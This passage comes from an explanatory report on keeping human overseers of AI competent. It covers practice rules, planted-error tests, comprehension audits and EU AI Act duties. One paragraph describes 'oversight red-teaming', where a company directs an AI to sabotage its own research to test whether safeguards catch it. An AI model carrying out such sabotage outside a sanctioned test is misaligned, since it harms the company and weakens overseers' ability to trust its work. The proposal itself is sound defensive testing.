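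About four weeks later, the scenario group was still ahead of the plain chatbot group, by 4.2 points. With only 18 students tested in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also dropped 20 of the original 131 students, for reasons including too little interaction with the system. Because the designs affected how students interacted, dropping them may have made the groups less comparable. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the scenarios taught more than studying without AI would have.

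*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people reflect on their own thinking during AI-assisted writing. About three days later, people who had seen the prompts recalled the topic of their first writing task 65% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They also did better at recalling a second task, done after the prompts were removed (54% compared with 38%), which suggests that the prompts may have had a lasting effect on how people worked. However, many participants skipped the follow-up survey, and remembering what an essay was about is very different from being able to judge it.

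Other promising designs have no results from delayed tests yet. For example, *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) studied a tutor that gives more help when learners struggle and less as they improve, but the study took place in one sitting and did not measure retention.

### Comparing the designs

The table below compares the designs on both outcomes. "Untested" means the experiments described here did not measure the outcome or could not attribute it to the design. No design has clear evidence of success on both.

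Most participants were also students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. The chess players had some established skill, but their trial measured how much people improved, not whether experts kept the skill they already had. The designs that helped people learn may also preserve an engineer's skill, but nobody has shown that they do.

The designs could be combined. The AI reviewer could show the engineer the code and the relevant policy, ask for her verdict, and then explain any likely misunderstanding before revealing its own verdict. This would use the evidence-only display to protect her judgement and the explanation to teach her. The combination is untested and would take longer than clicking "approve".

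| Design | Catching the assistant's errors now | Performing later without it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | Students often handed in its mistakes | Worse than no AI on an exam in the same session | Lost learning that students didn't notice |
| Hints without answers | Untested | Better than the free chatbot, about the same as no AI | Teachers must prepare each problem |
| Alerts without a button for answers | Untested | Better than alerts with a button, including weeks later; no randomised comparison with no AI | More effort during practice |
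| Tutor available after ten minutes | Untested | Possibly worse than immediate access; no reliable gain over no AI | Less time with the tutor |
| Answer first, wait or click for advice | Better than showing advice immediately, worse than no AI | Untested | Time and a more complex system |
| Evidence without a verdict | No worse than no AI when the AI is wrong, better when it is right | Untested | The person must weigh the evidence |
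| List of candidate answers | Fewer corrections than without AI, but not a randomised comparison | Untested | Reading several justifications |
| Contrastive explanations | Overall accuracy no lower than with ordinary explanations | Better than ordinary explanations minutes later; longer delays untested | Designers must know people's likely mistakes |
| Structured scenarios | Untested | Better than a plain chatbot immediately; inconclusive after four weeks | More back-and-forth |

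## Can practice rules and tests keep overseers competent?

Whatever design the online shop chooses for its AI reviewer, it can also have the engineer review some code without the AI and test how well she does. Nuclear plants and airlines have followed similar rules for decades. Their experience shows how regulators can require practice, but also how they can recommend it for years without finding out whether anyone does it.

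### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators at US power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning, including a full plant tour and the handovers between shifts.

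Hours on shift are a poor guide to how an operator would handle a fault, since most shifts pass without one. Operators therefore also have to pass a written examination and an annual operating test. They must practise emergencies such as a loss of coolant every year, and a failed instrument and a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. They can practise these on a simulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can run the tests itself instead of relying on the plant's report that its operators have passed.

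The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* sets a simpler minimum for airline pilots, who must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a suitable simulator, in the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The supervising pilot can ask for further manoeuvres and must then certify that the pilot is proficient. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand between take-off and landing.

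The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has tried to fill that gap with advice. The FAA had found from flight data that manual handling errors were increasing, and its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when appropriate, for example when the workload is low.

Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA could not tell whether the advice had worked. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation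 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

European advice is also still voluntary. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the EU aviation regulator EASA, describes airline policies ranging from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends that airlines use flight data to track how manual flying affects precision. It also wants them to choose carefully when pilots practise on commercial flights, because practising on real work can put other people at risk.

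The shop could avoid most of that risk by using old code changes with known faults as its simulator, but it would still have to decide how many changes the engineer should review without the AI each quarter. The rules for pilots and reactor operators don't help set that number, because they cover different skills and come with no evidence that three landings or seven shifts are enough. The shop would do better to start by measuring how quickly her skill fades and calculating how much of it to keep in reserve.

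### Counting practice and testing skill

Counting practice is easier than testing skill, but people who practise regularly can still perform poorly. The US auditors describe a 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation in which 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet their average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard. Some may have exaggerated how much they practised, which is another reason for employers not to rely on the count.

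A test can also measure the wrong thing. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during them, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Those pilots may have shown only that they could fly with the autopilot on. A company that lets engineers use a chatbot during a review test would have the same problem.

Monitoring automation is closer to an overseer's job, and the FAA had even less information about how well pilots do it. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening for call-outs, the phrases pilots say aloud to confirm what they have done or noticed. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. The auditors recommended defining such measures, but the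 FAA agreed only to define pilots' monitoring duties.

Software companies could make a similar mistake by counting code reviews. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that a second person reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for these changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

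A manager who counted only reviews would have missed this decline. Comments are a rough measure of attention, though, because AI may write more lines to do the same job, and automatic reviewers may now make some of the comments people used to make.

### Keeping people alert

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a version of this in a flight simulation. Participants steered, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines. In the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. Others took it over only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

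If ten minutes of manual work has a similar effect on reviewers, it would reduce inattention without taking much time. The shop could switch off the AI reviewer for a few changes each day, or only for engineers who have begun to miss errors. However, the experiment lasted an hour and a half, so it can't show whether such breaks preserve a skill over months or years.

Trainers can also let people see the automation fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses later checked more carefully for faults that triggered no alarm and overlooked fewer of them. But they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses and followed wrong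 ones as often as the others.

The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. An engineer who has seen the AI reviewer approve faulty code may check its approvals more carefully, yet still accept a wrong explanation when it flags something. Her training should therefore include both kinds of mistake.

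Some evidence of this kind comes from AI oversight itself. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent defects after seeing which of their solutions had failed, though the researchers didn't test them again on a later day.

Airport security tests screeners during their everyday work. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight away whether she caught or missed it. Real bombs are so rare that she might otherwise work for years without finding out whether she would notice one. The fake threats give her practice and let her employer measure how often she detects them.

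### Planting errors in an overseer's work

The shop could plant errors in code in the same way. Suppose a colleague plants faults in 40 of the 1,000 changes the engineer reviews in a quarter. The engineer flags 28 of them, a detection rate of 70%. With only 40 planted faults, her true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

She also flags 60 of the other 960 changes. Her colleagues examine these and find that 12 have real faults and 48 are sound. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, she caught about 70% of them, so there were about 17 and she missed about five. Her false-alarm rate is 48 out of roughly 943 sound changes, or 5.1%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2.

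Now suppose the planted faults were unrealistically easy, and she caught only 40% of the real ones. Then there were 30 real faults, and she missed 18. Her d′ for real faults is about 1.4, but the shop would still calculate 2.2 and expect only five missed faults.

Planted errors can be unrealistic. A colleague may choose obvious mistakes or write them in a recognisable style, and a screener may learn to spot the edges of an inserted image. Faults that once got past the shop's reviewers would be more realistic, if the engineer doesn't remember them. Asking an AI to invent faults takes less work, but an AI reviewer may find those faults easily, and the shop most needs people to catch the kind that AI reviewers miss.

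Tests can also mislead if people expect them. The US auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that tested pilots on abnormal events, presented both predictably, as is common in airline training, and with less warning. It found that the responses pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. An engineer who knows that this week's changes contain planted faults will probably read them more carefully than usual, so the test will measure her best performance.

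Planting errors all year round avoids this problem but changes the job, in the example by raising the number of faults from 17 to 57 per 1,000 changes. The extra faults may keep the engineer alert, but her detection rate could fall if the shop stopped planting them. Before the code goes live, the shop must also remove every planted fault she misses. Deliberate failures can also make operators lose trust in a system, as Bainbridge warned. The shop might reduce that risk by telling the engineer about each planted fault as soon as she has given her verdict, as airport software does.

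The shop also has to decide what the AI reviewer does with planted faults. If it flags them first, the shop learns little about the engineer. The shop could instead show her some faulty changes with the AI's approval and others with no AI verdict. If she catches the faults only when there is no verdict, she probably has automation bias. If she misses both kinds, she may have lost the skill or never learned it. The experts in the *EduPanel* study took a test of the first kind.

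Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues (2026) called oversight red-teaming. A company would direct an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling an experiment, and see whether the usual safeguards caught the sabotage. As described, this mainly tests automated safeguards, but the company could separately record what its staff noticed.

### Asking people to explain the work

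An engineer can catch planted faults in single changes and still not understand the system as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding at companies that use AI to do AI research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would study it without telling the team, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, the team would explain what the work does, why they did it that way and how it can fail. The team could use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the auditors' questions.

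The team would pass if at least one member could answer each important question. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole industry has only a limited understanding of that. The auditors would also look for signs that team members understood the work when they approved it, so that nobody could pass by cramming. If an expert left, the people continuing the work would have a limited time to learn it, about two months for an important system. The accounting firm that lost its only expert had no such rule.

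If a team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team filled the gap. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues would keep failures out of individuals' performance reviews, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

The auditors would check only a sample of the work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure:

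1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if all 17 teams passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, or higher if auditors sometimes pass teams that should fail.

No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would require two full-time auditors for three months and about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. They concede that if a pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. Planted errors could help distinguish the two. If teams with better audit results also caught more planted errors, the audits would be measuring something useful to oversight.

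The audits might make overseers more careful even before anyone fails one. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But companies rushing to compete have a reason to weaken the scheme, and auditors who depend on those companies for income or access have a reason to be lenient.

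Theoretical computer scientists have already adopted a simpler test of understanding. STOC, one of their leading conferences, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. The committee also limits each author to five submissions and makes all submissions public under their authors' names, so anyone who submits work they don't understand risks their reputation.

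A video is a weaker test than an audit because the author can rehearse it or read from an AI-written script, and nobody asks follow-up questions. But it is practical for large numbers of papers. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, and a ninety-minute meeting about each would take about 2,500 hours. The rules are experimental, and there is no evidence yet on whether the videos show which authors understand their papers.

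### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

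Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice, a test of unaided skill or a detection rate. The better reading seems to be that a doctor must have the necessary competence for as long as she oversees the system, though a hospital could argue that she only needed it when she was appointed. Unless someone tests her, neither the hospital nor a regulator will know whether she still has it. Telling overseers about automation bias is not enough either, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found.

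Even a determined regulator would struggle to enforce these duties. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria. One such criterion could be whether overseers catch planted errors, but regulators would have to decide which errors count and how many an overseer may miss.

They have some time to do so. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

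### What an oversight programme needs

Practice and tests can't make up for a badly organised job. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers monitoring a system need the right information and the ability to notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an action they can take in the time available. If the engineer misses the wrong exchange rate because she can't open the refund policy, more practice won't help. If her manager rewards her for approving changes quickly, she may do well on every test and still miss errors in her daily work.

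The framework also assigns oversight to people at several levels. The engineer judges single changes, someone else watches for patterns across hundreds of them, and a compliance officer checks that the shop meets its legal duties. Someone at a higher level could run the planted-error tests, since the engineer can't plant faults in her own work. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for planning oversight to a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also tried the template on three other cases but did not test whether it helps anyone catch more errors.

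They also recognise that using AI may weaken the expertise people need to oversee it, and call for deliberate investment in training and in maintaining skills over the long term. Most of the evidence on how to do that comes from outside AI oversight. Minimum practice rules come from reactors and aviation, tests with fake threats come from airports, and the experiments on manual control and training with failures used older kinds of automation. Researchers have planted errors in AI output to measure how well people check it, and have found that feedback on missed defects can improve later checks within a single session. No study has yet followed AI overseers for months to see whether regular practice or testing keeps them competent.

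The work must also be tolerable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points and concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities. If an employer adds practice and tests to such a job without allowing more time, its overseers may just hurry more.
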